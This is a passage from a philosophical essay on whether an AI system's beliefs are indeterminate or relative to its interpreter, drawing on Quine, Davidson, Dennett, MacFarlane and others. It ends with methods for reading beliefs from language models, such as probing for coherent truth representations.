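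Quine thinks questions about reference work the same way. If someone asks whether "rabbit" really refers to rabbits, we can ask, "Rabbits in what sense of 'rabbits'?" An answer has to use the words of some background language, and the same question arises about those words. In practice we end this series of questions by "acquiescing in our mother tongue", which means using its words without questioning them. Setting practice aside, Quine says it makes no sense to say absolutely what the objects of a theory are. We can only say how to interpret one theory in another.

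His argument has roughly these steps:

1. Nothing settles absolutely whether a word refers to rabbits, rabbit stages or rabbit parts.
2. Even so, saying that it refers to rabbits differs from saying that it refers to rabbit stages.
3. We can express this difference only in a background language, by translating the word as "rabbit" or as "rabbit stage".
4. So what a word refers to is relative to a background language and to a manual for translating the word into it.

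*Quine's metametaphysics* describes the doctrine as an attempt to save us from the puzzles of indeterminacy. But Quine keeps the indeterminacy. In the same work, he says that the linguist who prefers whole rabbits is following "his own imposition, toward settling what is objectively indeterminate" (quoted in *Quine's indeterminacies*).

The comparison with velocity is incomplete, however. The passenger has a speed relative to the track whether or not the track has a speed of its own, because relative speed depends only on how the distance between them is changing. But translating "gavagai" as "rabbit" seems to tell us what "gavagai" refers to only if "rabbit" already refers to something.

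### Field's objection

Field presses this point in "Quine and the Correspondence Theory" (1974). A correspondence theory explains the truth of sentences by relations between words and things in the world, and Field asks whether relative reference could be such a relation. Suppose a manual translates "gavagai" as "rabbit", so that "gavagai" refers to rabbits relative to that manual. This could mean either of two things:

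- The manual pairs "gavagai" with "rabbit", and "rabbit" refers to rabbits. But Quine denies that "rabbit" refers to rabbits absolutely, so we need a second manual for "rabbit", and the same question arises about that manual.
- The manual pairs "gavagai" with "rabbit", and that is all. This is clear enough, but it relates a word to another word and leaves out the animals.

So relative reference either presupposes absolute reference or isn't reference.

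Quine could reply that "'Rabbit' refers to rabbits" is trivially true for anyone using English, and needs no second manual. That stops the regress but leaves very little relativity, since only our choice of English word as the translation varies. Quine later came close to saying this himself in *Pursuit of Truth* (1990), where he wrote that to say "gavagai" denotes rabbits is to opt for a manual that translates it as "rabbit". The linguist's choice of manual adds no fact about the native word.

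Field's objection applies to belief in the numerical example, where Ann's and Ben's figures account for exactly the same preferences. The statement "Relative to Ann's interpretation, M's credence that the archive is a duplicate is 0.75" seems to mean that Ann's interpretation fits M's preferences and contains the figure 0.75. The fit is a fact about M, but Ben's interpretation fits too. The presence of 0.75 is a fact about Ann's figures, and would still be true if M had never existed. So the relative statement includes no fact about M that favours 0.75 over 0.5.

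It does not apply to Curry's view, because it is a fact about M whether its dispositions fit Ann's model of the belief, and also whether they fit Ben's. Curry's relativity is therefore more like the relativity of velocity than Quine's is. But it does not help when two interpretations do equally well by a single standard, as in the numerical example.

### Partial reference

Field had already proposed a way to accept indeterminacy without relativity. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued in 1973 that a term sometimes does not determinately refer to one of two things rather than the other, and that we should then say it "partially refers" to both. His example is "mass" as Newtonian physicists used it. Relativity theory distinguishes a body's rest mass, which does not depend on its speed, from its relativistic mass, which increases with speed. Newtonian physicists did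 not make this distinction, and nothing in their use of the word picks out one quantity rather than the other.

On Field's account, a sentence containing such a word is true if it comes out true whichever quantity we take the word to denote, false if it comes out false whichever we choose, and otherwise neither. "A body's momentum is its mass times its velocity" is true if "mass" denotes relativistic mass but false if it denotes rest mass. The reverse holds for "A body's mass does not depend on its speed." So each sentence is neither true nor false. But their conjunction is false, because no single quantity makes both of them true.

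None of this depends on who is interpreting the Newtonians. Their word partially refers to both quantities, and an interpreter who recognised only one would have missed something.

The account also applies to belief, as long as we compare whole interpretations. M's credence that the archive is a duplicate whose deletion would free no space is 0.25 on both Ann's figures and Ben's, so we can attribute it to M without qualification. M's credence that the archive is a duplicate is 0.75 on one set of figures and 0.5 on the other, so neither attribution is true or false. But we can't combine Ann's credences with Ben's desirabilities, because that would give desirabilities of 0, 0.75 and 1 to three propositions in the example that M finds equally desirable. Reference needs a similar restriction, since the proxy interpretation of M's words fits only if we reinterpret the names and predicates together.

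### Davidson's objection

Davidson accepted that reference is indeterminate. *Davidson on reference* (Williams 2012) explains that he thought there was no fact of the matter at all about what our words refer to. This did not trouble him, because he regarded reference as a "theoretical construct, whose function is exhausted in stating the truth-conditions for sentences". He thought we lose nothing by using either of two theories that assign different objects to "rabbit" but agree about when each sentence is true.

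In "The Inscrutability of Reference" (1979), he argues that Quine cannot go on to make reference relative. González Hernández (2024), in *La inescrutabilidad de la referencia y su carácter restrictivo*, reconstructs the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. If ontology is relative, a word refers to one object relative to one theory and to a different object relative to another.
2. Each theory must therefore fix which object the word refers to.
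3. If reference is inscrutable, no theory can do this, because we can always exchange the objects again in a way that fits the evidence equally well.
4. So anyone who accepts that reference is inscrutable cannot coherently say that ontology is relative.

Davidson allows that we can choose arbitrarily what a speaker's words refer to. But we make the choice in our own language, which serves as the metalanguage for describing the speaker's words, and the choice fixes the objects "only if the relativized 'refers' of the metalanguage has somehow been nailed down". Davidson argues that we cannot nail down reference for any language.

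Bennett (1985), in *Critical notice of Davidson's Inquiries into Truth and Interpretation*, agrees with Davidson that we cannot make the reference of "rabbit" determinate by adding "in language L". Bennett illustrates the view they reject by comparing this to adding "to FDR" to "The packing of the Supreme Court was useful", which otherwise leaves open whom the packing was useful to. Bennett suspects that Quine would reject the view too, but is unsure what Quine did mean by ontological relativity.

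Quine's text supports Bennett's suspicion. Quine says that only practice ends the regress of background languages, so he can hardly have thought that naming a language would end it. Davidson's argument refutes the idea that a relative statement about reference is fully determinate, but it doesn't refute the modest claim that we have to choose which of our sentences to use to interpret someone else's. According to Bennett, Davidson accepts this claim and objects only to calling it ontological relativity.

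González Hernández defends Quine in a different way, arguing that inscrutability rules out only an absolute ontology. We can still commit to the existence of rabbits from within a theory, without establishing what "rabbit" uniquely refers to. That seems right about our own commitments, since a biologist can count rabbits without settling any questions about reference. But it does not follow that a foreign speaker's word refers to rabbits relative to the biologist's theory.

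Davidson's argument carries over to belief less well than Field's. It works only if we can exchange the objects again in every background language. Ann and Ben can write their interpretations of M using the same English sentences and numerals, and they can see that 0.75 differs from 0.5 without settling what "archive" ultimately refers to. A similar regress would arise only if the content of Ann's interpretation depended on what someone else took her to believe.

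### Dennett's two claims about belief

Davidson's disagreement with Daniel Dennett is about belief itself. Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) begins with two opposing pictures. On the first, whether someone has a belief is like whether they have a virus. It is an objective matter inside them, and an observer can make good guesses about it. On the second, it is like whether someone has talent or style, where we tend to say it "all depends on what you're interested in".

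Dennett rejects the choice between them. He calls belief a "perfectly objective phenomenon", but thinks an observer can discern it only by adopting a predictive strategy, the intentional stance. The observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, a system whose behavior this strategy reliably predicts is a believer, and its beliefs are the ones it has under the most predictive interpretation.

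To show that the success of the intentional strategy is objective, Dennett imagines Martians who can predict the stock market by calculating the movements of particles, down to how a broker's fingers will move when he orders 500 shares of General Motors. Unless they also notice that countless other movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market, they have missed a pattern that is really there. Dennett calls it intolerable to say that something is a believer from one observer's point of view but not from a cleverer observer's. Observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but their choice does not determine whether it works.

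So far this is not interpreter-relativity, but Dennett makes further concessions. When people deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe. He denies that this is a surrender to relativism, because it is an objective matter when and why there is no fact. He also grants that different cultures, with different interests, might attribute different beliefs to the same person. We could compare how well each interpretation predicts what the person does, but two might do about equally well and better than any others. He adds that the presence of one pattern does not rule out the presence of another.

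Dennett thinks such ties between interpretations are negligible in practice for human beings. The computer scientist John McCarthy had compared interpretation to code-breaking, where a longer message is less likely to have two unrelated solutions. By contrast, the state we call a simple thermostat's belief that the room is too cold could just as well control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, if someone connected it differently. If we add an eye that can recognise shivering people, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy fuel, fewer and fewer alternative interpretations will fit. By this standard, M has a richer connection to the world than a thermostat but a poorer one than a person, so unresolvable ties are more likely for M than for its engineers.

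### Two real patterns

A decade later, in *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) explained what makes a pattern real. He printed rectangles of 900 dots that showed black and white bars with various amounts of random error. The least efficient way to transmit such a picture is to report the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits. If a shorter description is enough to reproduce it, such as "ten black, ten white, and so on, except at the following places", the picture contains a real pattern, even if nobody notices it.

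The same data may contain more than one pattern. One observer, Jones, uses a simple description with many errors, and another, Brown, uses a complicated one with fewer. Both can make money by betting on the next dot. Dennett thinks the choice between the descriptions may depend on how quickly each observer can calculate, how much effort they can put in and how dangerous a mistake would be.

Dennett then applies this to belief. Brown and Jones have rival interpretations of a woman called Ella, which mostly agree but sometimes lead to different predictions. In the most dramatic case, Brown predicts that she will decide to kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. If Brown is right, that need not refute Jones, who expected some failures and has had successes where Brown failed. Dennett thinks we can refute an interpretation by showing that its defenders have to invent ever more absurd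 stories to protect it. But he also thinks two interpretations could both predict well over the long run and still disagree about crucial cases.

A similar case for M might look like this. Ann and Ben each use their interpretation to predict whether M will make a backup before deleting each of 1,000 files, with these results:

| Result | Number of files |
|---|---|
| Both right | 850 |
| Both wrong | 50 |
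| Only Ann right | 50 |
| Only Ben right | 50 |

Ann and Ben each predict correctly for 900 files. If they can't describe, in terms of beliefs and desires, any difference between the files on which Ann did better and those on which Ben did, neither can use the results to improve. The engineers might be able to predict every backup from M's activations. But Dennett says that using such details means leaving the intentional stance for a more laborious kind of prediction, and that both interpreters had deliberately treated those details as noise.

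We could choose between interpretations by counting the bits needed to state each one and list its exceptions, and preferring the smaller total. Without an interpretation, recording what M did with 1,000 files takes 1,000 bits. Listing the exceptions takes about 464 bits for an interpretation that is wrong about 100 files and about 282 bits for one that is wrong about 50. The more accurate interpretation therefore has the smaller total unless it takes at least 182 bits more to state. This rule would settle some disputes that Dennett leaves to the observer's purposes. It would not settle a dispute if the two totals were equal, and the number of bits needed to state an interpretation depends partly on the language we use.

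### What Dennett's conclusion amounts to

Dennett describes the result in two ways. He says that "no deeper fact of the matter" could establish that one interpretation gives Ella's real beliefs and the other does not. This suggests indeterminacy, since neither interpretation is the true one. But he also says there could be "two different, but equally real, patterns", and that the choice between them would be up to the observer, which suggests that each interpretation is right about something.

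Curry develops the second description into a form of relativity. If the priest and the deacon predict the parishioner equally well, there is one fact about what she believes relative to the priest's stance and another relative to the deacon's. Both facts are objective, and anyone could in principle discover them.

But two real patterns do not have to be relative to anyone. Ella's behaviour contains both the pattern that Brown describes and the pattern that Jones describes, whichever one an observer uses. This is pluralism about patterns. Brown's choice determines only which pattern he talks about. To get from pluralism to relativity, we need to add that the truth of "Ella believes this" depends on which pattern the observer has chosen.

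Dennett doesn't clearly add this premise. In *True Believers*, a person believes whatever the best interpretation attributes to them. If two interpretations tie for best and disagree, this definition doesn't settle what the person believes. *Real Patterns* mentions an earlier example in which two people agree exactly about what a machine will do but describe it as different kinds of computer and disagree about which of its actions are errors. Dennett says that the question of which computer it really is "has no answer". He does not say that the answer depends on the observer. So the reading that best fits the two essays is that both patterns are objectively there and it is indeterminate which of them gives the person's beliefs. Curry's reading is a possible extension of this, and his account of models supplies the extra premise.

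Looking inside the system may not supply a deeper fact either. In *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, Dennett (1990) recalls umpiring a baseball game in which he signalled "out" with his thumb while shouting "safe". He could not say which he had meant when asked. He decided to go by the word because he had more practice at speaking than at signalling, but anyone else could have reasoned the same way. He supposes that a brain scan might have found both intentions. M's case would be similar if the engineers found one internal state behind its answer and another behind the backup. Dennett admits that an internal state would sometimes settle the question, but the umpire's case suggests that it need not.

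### Temperature scales

Davidson thought indeterminacy was much less dramatic than this. In a passage that Dennett quotes, he compares rival interpretations to temperature scales. Air at 32 degrees Fahrenheit is also at 0 degrees Celsius, and nobody concludes that temperature is unreal. *A Defense of Derangement* quotes a similar example about how much someone values three alternatives. If the numbers 1, 2 and 3 capture everything meaningful about the values, so do −17, −2 and 13. The new numbers are the old ones multiplied by 15, minus 32, and on both scales the second alternative is halfway between the others. Davidson concludes that indeterminacy "marks the fact that certain apparent distinctions are not significant".

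This fits notational variants. Any question about the air, such as whether it is colder than yesterday, gets the same answer in Celsius as in Fahrenheit, unless the question is about the numbers themselves. It also fits proxy functions, which leave the truth values of sentences unchanged. In Davidson's example, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "Rome" refers to an area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" applies to areas 100 miles south of cities in Italy.

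Ann and Ben give different answers to the same questions about M, and no choice of units explains the difference, even though a formula turns Ben's figures into Ann's. On Ben's figures, M thinks the archive is as likely to be a duplicate as not. On Ann's, M thinks it is three times as likely to be a duplicate as not. Ben also puts the desirability of the tautology for M exactly halfway between those of "duplicate" and "not a duplicate", while Ann puts it much closer to that of "duplicate".

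If the figures are merely variants, since they produce the same preferences, then the questions on which they differ, including whether M believes the archive is a duplicate, would not be about anything real. M's preferences would be real, but the belief would not. The comparison with thermometers fits Ella even less well, because Brown and Jones sometimes make different predictions, whereas two accurate thermometers never give conflicting readings. Dennett calls it "a flawed analogy" for this reason.

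One of Davidson's own examples also seems to involve more than a change of scale. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a speaker who calls emeralds "blue". We can say that she means green by "blue" and correctly believes that emeralds are green, or that she means blue by it and wrongly believes that they are blue. Davidson allows either interpretation if we apply it consistently. Yet the first attributes a true belief to her and the second a false one, whereas converting Fahrenheit to Celsius never turns a correct reading into a mistaken one. More evidence, such as what she calls the sky, might settle which interpretation is right. If it didn't, Davidson would have to explain why the difference between the two beliefs is not significant.

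According to Curry, Davidson replied to Dennett that whenever we ask whether a person has some attitude, one answer is correct, and that Dennett had given no reason to think otherwise. Curry connects this reply with Davidson's idea of triangulation, in which two interpreters compare their responses to each other and to the objects around them. Davidson argues that to do this they have to assume that they share one world and that there is a single truth about it, including about what other people believe. On this view, if two interpretations really conflict, one of them must make the believer less intelligible, even when both predict equally well.

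Interpreters may have to assume that, but a shared assumption can be false. Davidson would still need to show that two conflicting interpretations can never make someone equally intelligible. Ann's and Ben's figures both make M perfectly rational. What M has read about the catalogue might favour one of them. But if M has read only that between half and three quarters of the archives are duplicates, credences of 0.5 and 0.75 both seem reasonable, and it is hard to see how either interpretation would make M more intelligible than the other does.

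## How the two theses differ in logic, and what each needs besides rival interpretations

Suppose two interpretations of M are equally good, but according to only one of them, M believes the archive is a duplicate. This is consistent with both the indeterminacy thesis and the interpreter-relativity thesis. The two theses differ over the statement "M believes the archive is a duplicate", which doesn't mention an interpretation.

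### Four rules for truth

Let p be the proposition that the archive is a duplicate. "M believes p" is true on Ann's interpretation and false on Ben's. This difference alone does not amount to relativism, because logicians often work out truth relative to something. For example, "x is older than Archive" is true if x stands for Ledger and false if x stands for Archive. Logicians use such results to decide whether "Every file is older than Archive" is true, but nobody concludes that the truth of that sentence depends on what x stands for. MacFarlane (2014) argues in *Assessment Sensitivity* that relativism depends on a later step, in which a theory moves from truth relative to a parameter to the truth of a statement somebody makes.

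There are at least four ways to take that step for "M believes p". An interpretation is admissible if it meets every standard a correct interpretation must meet.

- **One correct interpretation:** the statement is true if it is true on the correct interpretation, even if nobody can find out which one that is.
- **All admissible interpretations:** the statement is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither.
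- **The attributor's interpretation:** the statement is true if it is true on the interpretation that the speaker's own standards select.
- **The assessor's interpretation:** whoever makes the statement, it is true as assessed by a given person if it is true on the interpretation that this person's standards select.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers, called epistemicists, defend a rule like the first for vague words. They hold that everyone who grows up has a last day of being a child, although we cannot know which day it is. Timothy Williamson explains this ignorance by saying that knowledge needs a margin for error. If someone would stop being a child tomorrow, we would be right only by luck to call them a child today. Even knowing a person's exact age does not reveal the boundary, so the engineers' complete record of M does not rule out a similar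 view of belief.

Philosophers call the second rule supervaluation. Field's treatment of Newtonian "mass" follows it, and Varzi (2007), in *Supervaluationism and Its Logics*, explains it for vague language, where each admissible interpretation is a way of making the language precise. Fine defends the rule in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* by arguing that making a vague sentence more precise should preserve any truth value it already has. A sentence that could be made either true or false must therefore have been neither beforehand. Others prefer to call such a sentence both true and false, but Fine thinks this difference may be only verbal.

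### What the rules imply about Ann and Ben

Suppose Ann sincerely says "M believes p" and Ben sincerely says "M does not believe p". Suppose also that each has applied their own standards correctly and that, if more than one interpretation is admissible, both of theirs are.

| Rule | Ann's statement | "M believes p or it does not" | Do they disagree? | Who is mistaken? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One correct interpretation | True or false, perhaps unknowably | True | Yes | One of them |
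| All admissible interpretations | Neither true nor false | True | Yes | Neither says anything false, or anything true |
| The attributor's interpretation | True | True | At most in a weak sense | Neither |
| The assessor's interpretation | True as Ann assesses it, false as Ben does | True | Yes | Ben as Ann assesses it, Ann as Ben does |

Under supervaluation, "M believes p or it does not" is true even though neither half is. The first half is true on Ann's interpretation and the second on Ben's, so the whole sentence is true on both. Similarly, "Some exact number is M's credence in p" is true on every set of figures in the numerical example, but we cannot truly say of any particular number that it is M's credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a worry about whether it is honest to assert such a sentence and then add that there isn't really any such number. The assertion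 is misleading if it suggests that someone could look for the number, but accurate if it means only that each admissible interpretation assigns one.

Supervaluation also means that Ben could show that Ann's statement is not true without showing that M does not believe p, since his own statement is not true either. "One of them is right" is still true if "right" means only that M is as the person says, because exactly one of the two engineers is right in that sense on each interpretation. It is false if "right" means that the person's statement is true on all admissible interpretations. Supervaluationists who define truth in this second way have to give up the principle that a statement "S" is true if and only if S.

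The attributor's rule comes in two versions. In *An Interview with Herman Cappelen* (Filosofisk supplement), Cappelen distinguishes making a standard part of a claim's content from using it to evaluate whether the claim is true. If the standard is part of the content, Ann and Ben each describe M by their own standards, so their statements are compatible. MacFarlane (2006), in *Relativism and Disagreement*, calls this the problem of lost disagreement.

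On the other version, Ann accepts the same proposition that Ben rejects, but each person's own standards determine whether that person's belief is accurate. Ben cannot adopt Ann's belief without changing his mind, and MacFarlane counts this as one kind of disagreement, though it is a weak kind because both beliefs can be accurate. He compares it to a case in which one person accepts at 2 p.m. that Joe is sitting and another rejects this at 3 p.m. If the proposition does not include a time, one accepts exactly what the other rejects, yet they are not really in conflict. This version also awkwardly requires Ben to say that Ann's belief is accurate although what she believes is false.

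The assessor's rule gives Ann and Ben a stronger disagreement, because nobody, whatever their standards, can assess both beliefs as accurate. But each belief can still be accurate as its own holder assesses it. MacFarlane accepts that this makes such disagreements less robust than ordinary factual ones, in which the two beliefs can't both be accurate even in this way.

### The ideal interpreter's report

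Byrne thinks that when it is indeterminate whether M believes p, an interpreter who knows everything about M and never misapplies a standard is still not free to choose between the two answers. He considers two physically identical subjects in identical surroundings, and supposes that the interpreter could permissibly interpret one as believing p and the other as not believing it. If the interpreter's verdicts settle what people believe, the two subjects could then differ in their beliefs without differing physically. Byrne concludes that the interpreter should instead report that both subjects "indeterminately" believe p.

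Engineers could produce nearly such a pair by running two copies of M on the same inputs with the same random draws. Suppose Ann's and Ben's interpretations tie, and an engineer tosses a coin to decide which copy gets Ann's interpretation and which gets Ben's. The engineer has then described the copies as different when they are not.

"M indeterminately believes p" means that M believes p on some interpretations and not on others. It does not describe a third state of mind between belief and disbelief, or being half convinced, which is having a credence of about 0.5. Ben attributes such a credence to M, and Ann denies it. Supervaluationists can express the indeterminacy with the word "definitely". On the simplest treatment that Varzi describes, "M definitely believes p" is true on an interpretation only if "M believes p" is true on all interpretations. "M definitely believes p" and "M definitely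 does not believe p" are then both false. The ideal interpreter can truly assert that M neither definitely believes p nor definitely does not.

An ideal interpreter who accepts interpreter-relativity would instead report that M believes p by Ann's standards but not by Ben's. If pressed for a yes or no, this interpreter would answer by his or her own standards. That answer would be true under either relativist rule, at least as the interpreter assesses it.

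However, a theory that defines belief by what an interpreter would judge need not be relativist. Byrne compares such theories to the view that something is morally good if and only if an idealised, impartial human observer would judge it good. On that view, a person from another society who disagrees with the impartial observer is mistaken. If two equally acceptable ideal interpreters disagreed about a subject's belief, Byrne would call that indeterminacy.

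### Whether the two theses are the same

The two theses might seem to differ only in wording, because defenders of both accept that M believes p on Ann's interpretation but not on Ben's, and both can treat these statements as true for everyone. Cappelen makes a similar point about humour. "By Herman's standards this is fun" can be true without qualification, and people who don't find it fun can agree.

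But the theses still conflict over Ann's plain statement, which contains no such phrase. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relativism* describes relativists as holding that claims of the relevant kind are true only once someone specifies or supplies a framework. A relativist about belief thinks that Ann supplies one when she speaks, or that her listeners supply one when they assess what she says. A defender of indeterminacy thinks that nothing singles out one interpretation, and that her statement is therefore not true.

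The two theses also differ on whether the truth of the statement depends on an interpreter. Under supervaluation, the interpretations are like the possible values of x, and nobody has to hold them. Lewis likewise treats his all-knowing interpreter as a device that is safe "so long as we can take it or leave it alone". Byrne calls an interpreter otiose if a theory would work just as well without one. Suppose someone claimed that to believe snow is white is to be disposed to produce the words "snow is white". We could add an interpreter who knows the subject's dispositions and reports the belief, but the interpreter would contribute nothing. By contrast, Curry requires M to fit the model of an actual person who attributes beliefs.

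The theses also differ on whether Ann should retract a past statement. Suppose she says in March that M believes the archive is a duplicate, and adopts Ben's standards in June. If the attributor's standards determine whether her statement is true, she can let it stand. If the assessor's standards do, she should retract it. If it is indeterminate what M believes, she should not have made the statement in March.

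MacFarlane thinks withdrawals like this are essential for distinguishing the two kinds of relativity. Under both, Ann should at any given moment believe whatever her current standards support. When she gives up a belief, she doesn't need to do anything about having held it before. But an assertion is a past act that she can leave standing or take back, and the two kinds of relativity differ on whether she should take it back.

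Both theses can also apply to the same system. Suppose Ann expects a believer to "usually" say that the archive is a duplicate, and M says so for 60 of 100 phrasings of the question. If her standards don't settle whether 60 is enough, it is indeterminate relative to Ann whether M believes p, so specifying an interpreter does not guarantee a definite answer. It may still be definitely false relative to Ben that M believes p.

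### What indeterminacy needs

Rival interpretations do not establish either thesis, because the first rule is compatible with any number of them. Both theses need further premises.

Suppose the electronic clock in a swimming race shows the same time for two swimmers, to the hundredth of a second. If the winner is whoever touches the wall first, one of them may have won even though no one can tell which. If the rules define the winner as the swimmer with the lowest time on the clock, there is no further fact about which of the two won. The clock readings are the same in both cases, but they are evidence of who won under the first rule and determine who won under the second.

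An argument for indeterminacy about belief therefore needs three premises:

1. The rival interpretations answer to the same standard.
2. They really tie under that standard, given all the facts it takes into account, and no other interpretation does better.
3. Nothing outside the standard could break the tie.

The first premise rules out cases in which the interpreters merely want different things from an interpretation. Without the second, the engineers might find that one interpretation is better after examining more of M's behaviour or internal workings. The third requires the standard to define which interpretation is correct, rather than serve as a way of detecting it. Quine's physicalism supports this third premise only if the standard already takes account of every physical fact that matters to belief.

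The numerical example is a good candidate for indeterminacy because its set-up makes the first two premises true. The third is doubtful, since M's evidence, or some internal process that represents how likely things are, might favour one set of figures. Anyone who thinks it does will say that the standard was incomplete, and that Ann and Ben have found two partial descriptions of M that meet it equally well.

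### What relativity needs

Relativity requires interpreters with different standards, none of which is the single correct one. These standards must also affect what an attribution means or whether it is true.

To see why the last condition matters, suppose two jurors both think there is a 95 per cent chance that the defendant took some money. One votes to convict whenever the chance is above 90 per cent, and the other only when it is above 99 per cent. They therefore vote differently, and perhaps nothing shows that either standard is correct. But their standards concern how much evidence to require, so whether the defendant took the money doesn't depend on which juror we ask. Likewise, if Ann and Ben differ only in how much evidence they want before attributing a belief to an AI, that difference doesn't make what the AI believes relative to the interpreter.

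Ann and Ben's original dispute, over what M says and what it does, is a better candidate for relativity than the numerical example, because their standards differ. Curry supports the claim that neither standard is privileged by pointing out that people attribute beliefs not only to predict behaviour but also to regulate it, to pass judgement and even to look cool in front of their friends. He argues that this leads to relativity even if some norm must govern each attribution, because the norm would vary with the purpose.

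This makes it plausible that different standards are useful for different purposes, but one of them may still be correct, as with doctors' conceptions of malaria. Curry can answer that the presence of a parasite determines who has malaria, but nothing plays that role for belief. Someone who thinks beliefs are internal representations will disagree.

The way people talk is some evidence about whether standards affect the truth of attributions. MacFarlane observes that "No" is a strange response to a plain report of someone's taste, as in "I like this" and "No, I don't like it". But if Ann says "M believes p", Ben can naturally answer "No, it doesn't." So Ann doesn't seem to be saying only that M meets her standards. This counts against building the standards into the content of her statement, but they could still determine whether the statement is true.

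Ben's "No" would be just as natural if there were one correct answer. He and Ann could also be trying to agree on a standard. Cappelen thinks people often do this when they argue about what is funny, and Ann and Ben have a reason to do it because they run the same system. He adds that our sense of disagreement fades when we imagine creatures very different from us, such as talking animals, calling something fun. The assessor's rule would still predict a genuine disagreement with them.

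The attempt to find a common standard can't explain every disagreement, though. MacFarlane describes two research groups that have never heard of each other. One concludes that an epidemic probably came from birds, and the other that it probably did not. They seem to disagree even though they are not negotiating. Two companies that had each studied M and reached opposite conclusions about its beliefs would be in the same position. The evidence from conversation makes relativity a serious option for Ann and Ben but does not establish it.

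### Whether indeterminacy covers both cases

A defender of indeterminacy could reply that relativity is unnecessary. If neither Ann's standard nor Ben's is privileged, perhaps it is indeterminate which is correct. The admissible interpretations would then include all those that either standard selects. "M believes p" would be true on some and false on others, so it would be neither true nor false.

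This works well when the standards differ only in where they draw a line. Suppose everyone agrees that M's credence in p is 0.8, but Ann thinks belief requires a credence of at least 0.7 and Ben thinks at least 0.9. Ordinary usage doesn't settle the figure. In a passage that Varzi quotes, Lewis suggests that speakers of a vague language follow a convention that confines them to a cluster of similar precise languages but doesn't select one, and that indeterminacies arise wherever those languages differ. On this view, Ann and Ben are each treating one language in the cluster as if it were the only one, so it seems reasonable to conclude that neither has said anything true.

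The same reply is coherent in the original dispute, but it does not reduce relativity to indeterminacy, because Curry thinks Ann's statement is true, and on this reply it is not. Under supervaluation, a statement has to be true on every admissible interpretation, so admitting another standard can remove truths about what M believes but never add any. If the defender admits every standard that a competent person might use, there may be very few truths left about anyone's beliefs. A relativist does not have this problem, because admitting Ben's standard removes no truths relative to Ann.

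The defender therefore has to limit which standards are admissible. Varzi calls this a notoriously difficult question for supervaluation, partly because the word "admissible" may itself be vague. The relativist has to defend the claim that speakers or assessors supply standards that affect truth. Which task is harder depends on how the word "believes" works, which no further study of M would settle.

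Relativity cannot cover both cases either, because Ann and Ben share a standard in the numerical example. Ann might choose 0.75, but if choosing it were enough to make it true relative to her, she could have made 0.5 true relative to her in the same way. So relativity requires interpreters to have different standards, while indeterminacy may arise whether or not they do.

### Questions to ask about a disagreement

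When two people disagree about what a system believes, it helps to ask the following questions in order:

1. Do their statements conflict? They do not if the two people mean different subjects, times or things by "believe", or if their interpretations are notational variants.
2. Has either person made a mistake about the facts, or misapplied his or her own standard? If so, correct the mistake and see whether they still disagree.
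3. Do their standards concern what belief is, or only how much evidence to require? If they concern only evidence, there may be a fact that the evidence does not settle.
4. Do they have the same standard? If not, go to question 7.
5. Does one interpretation meet the shared standard better than the other? If so, the shared standard favours that interpretation and there is no tie.
6. Could anything outside the standard make one interpretation true? If so, there may be a hidden fact. If not, it is indeterminate what the system believes.
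7. If the standards differ, is one of them correct, and not just more useful? If so, the person who applies it is right, even if nobody can tell who that is.
8. If neither standard is correct, does the truth of the plain statement depend on the standards of whoever makes or assesses it? If so, the belief is relative to an interpreter. If not, it is indeterminate, because nothing selects one of the standards.

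For the priest and the deacon, Curry stipulates the answers to the early questions, but he and his critics disagree about the last two. In the numerical example, only the answer to question 6 is in doubt.

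## What happens when methods of reading beliefs from language models disagree

Researchers now have records of real language models almost as complete as Ann and Ben's record of M, and several methods for reading beliefs from these models. The methods often give different answers. Each answer is one piece of evidence that a whole interpretation has to explain, so two conflicting answers are not yet two rival interpretations. The list of questions about disagreements helps identify the cause of a conflict.

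### Four conditions for a belief

Two results can tie only under a shared standard, and Herrmann and Levinstein propose one. They think a representation inside a language model counts as a belief to the extent that it meets four conditions:

- Accuracy: what the representation marks as true should mostly be true, on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer. Otherwise the representation could not help to explain why the model performs well.
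- Coherence: the model's credences should roughly obey the laws of probability, and rewording should make no difference. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same credence as "The dog is to the left of the cup".
- Uniformity: researchers should be able to read the representation in the same way whether the subject is cities, numbers or job applicants.
- Use: the model should draw on the representation, in the way one draws on a belief, when it produces its output.

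Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by altering it. Suppose they shift a model's representation of "Umbrellas help keep people dry" from true towards false. If the model then recommends going out in the rain with a newspaper instead of an umbrella, it was probably using that representation.

Accuracy alone is not enough to identify a model's beliefs, because researchers can test it only on settled questions, where many other properties coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online. Coherence is also insufficient on its own, since what most Westerners believe may be about as coherent as the truth. The conditions can also conflict when applied together, since each comes in degrees, and Herrmann and Levinstein give no rule for weighing one against another.

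Uniformity also depends partly on the researchers. Herrmann and Levinstein call it a pragmatic requirement, meant to ensure the representation is useful to us, and they expect high uniformity to look different as techniques improve. This need not make belief relative to an interpreter, because better tools may reveal a uniformity that was already there. But if usefulness to present-day researchers were part of what belief is, a model could acquire beliefs just because someone invented a better probe.

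### Searching for truth without an answer key

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues tried to find what a model knows by relying on coherence. Their method was attractive because nobody would need to label statements as true or false beforehand. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, explain how it works. Researchers turn each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and record the model's activity for each. They subtract the average activity for each kind of ending, so that a probe cannot simply detect the last word. Then they train a probe that gives every text a number between 0 and 1. If p⁺ is the number for the "yes" text and p⁻ the number for the "no" text, training minimises the total, over all questions, of

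(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second term is zero when one of the numbers is 0, which discourages the probe from assigning 0.5 to every statement. Burns and colleagues argued that few features of a model other than its knowledge would fit this pattern.

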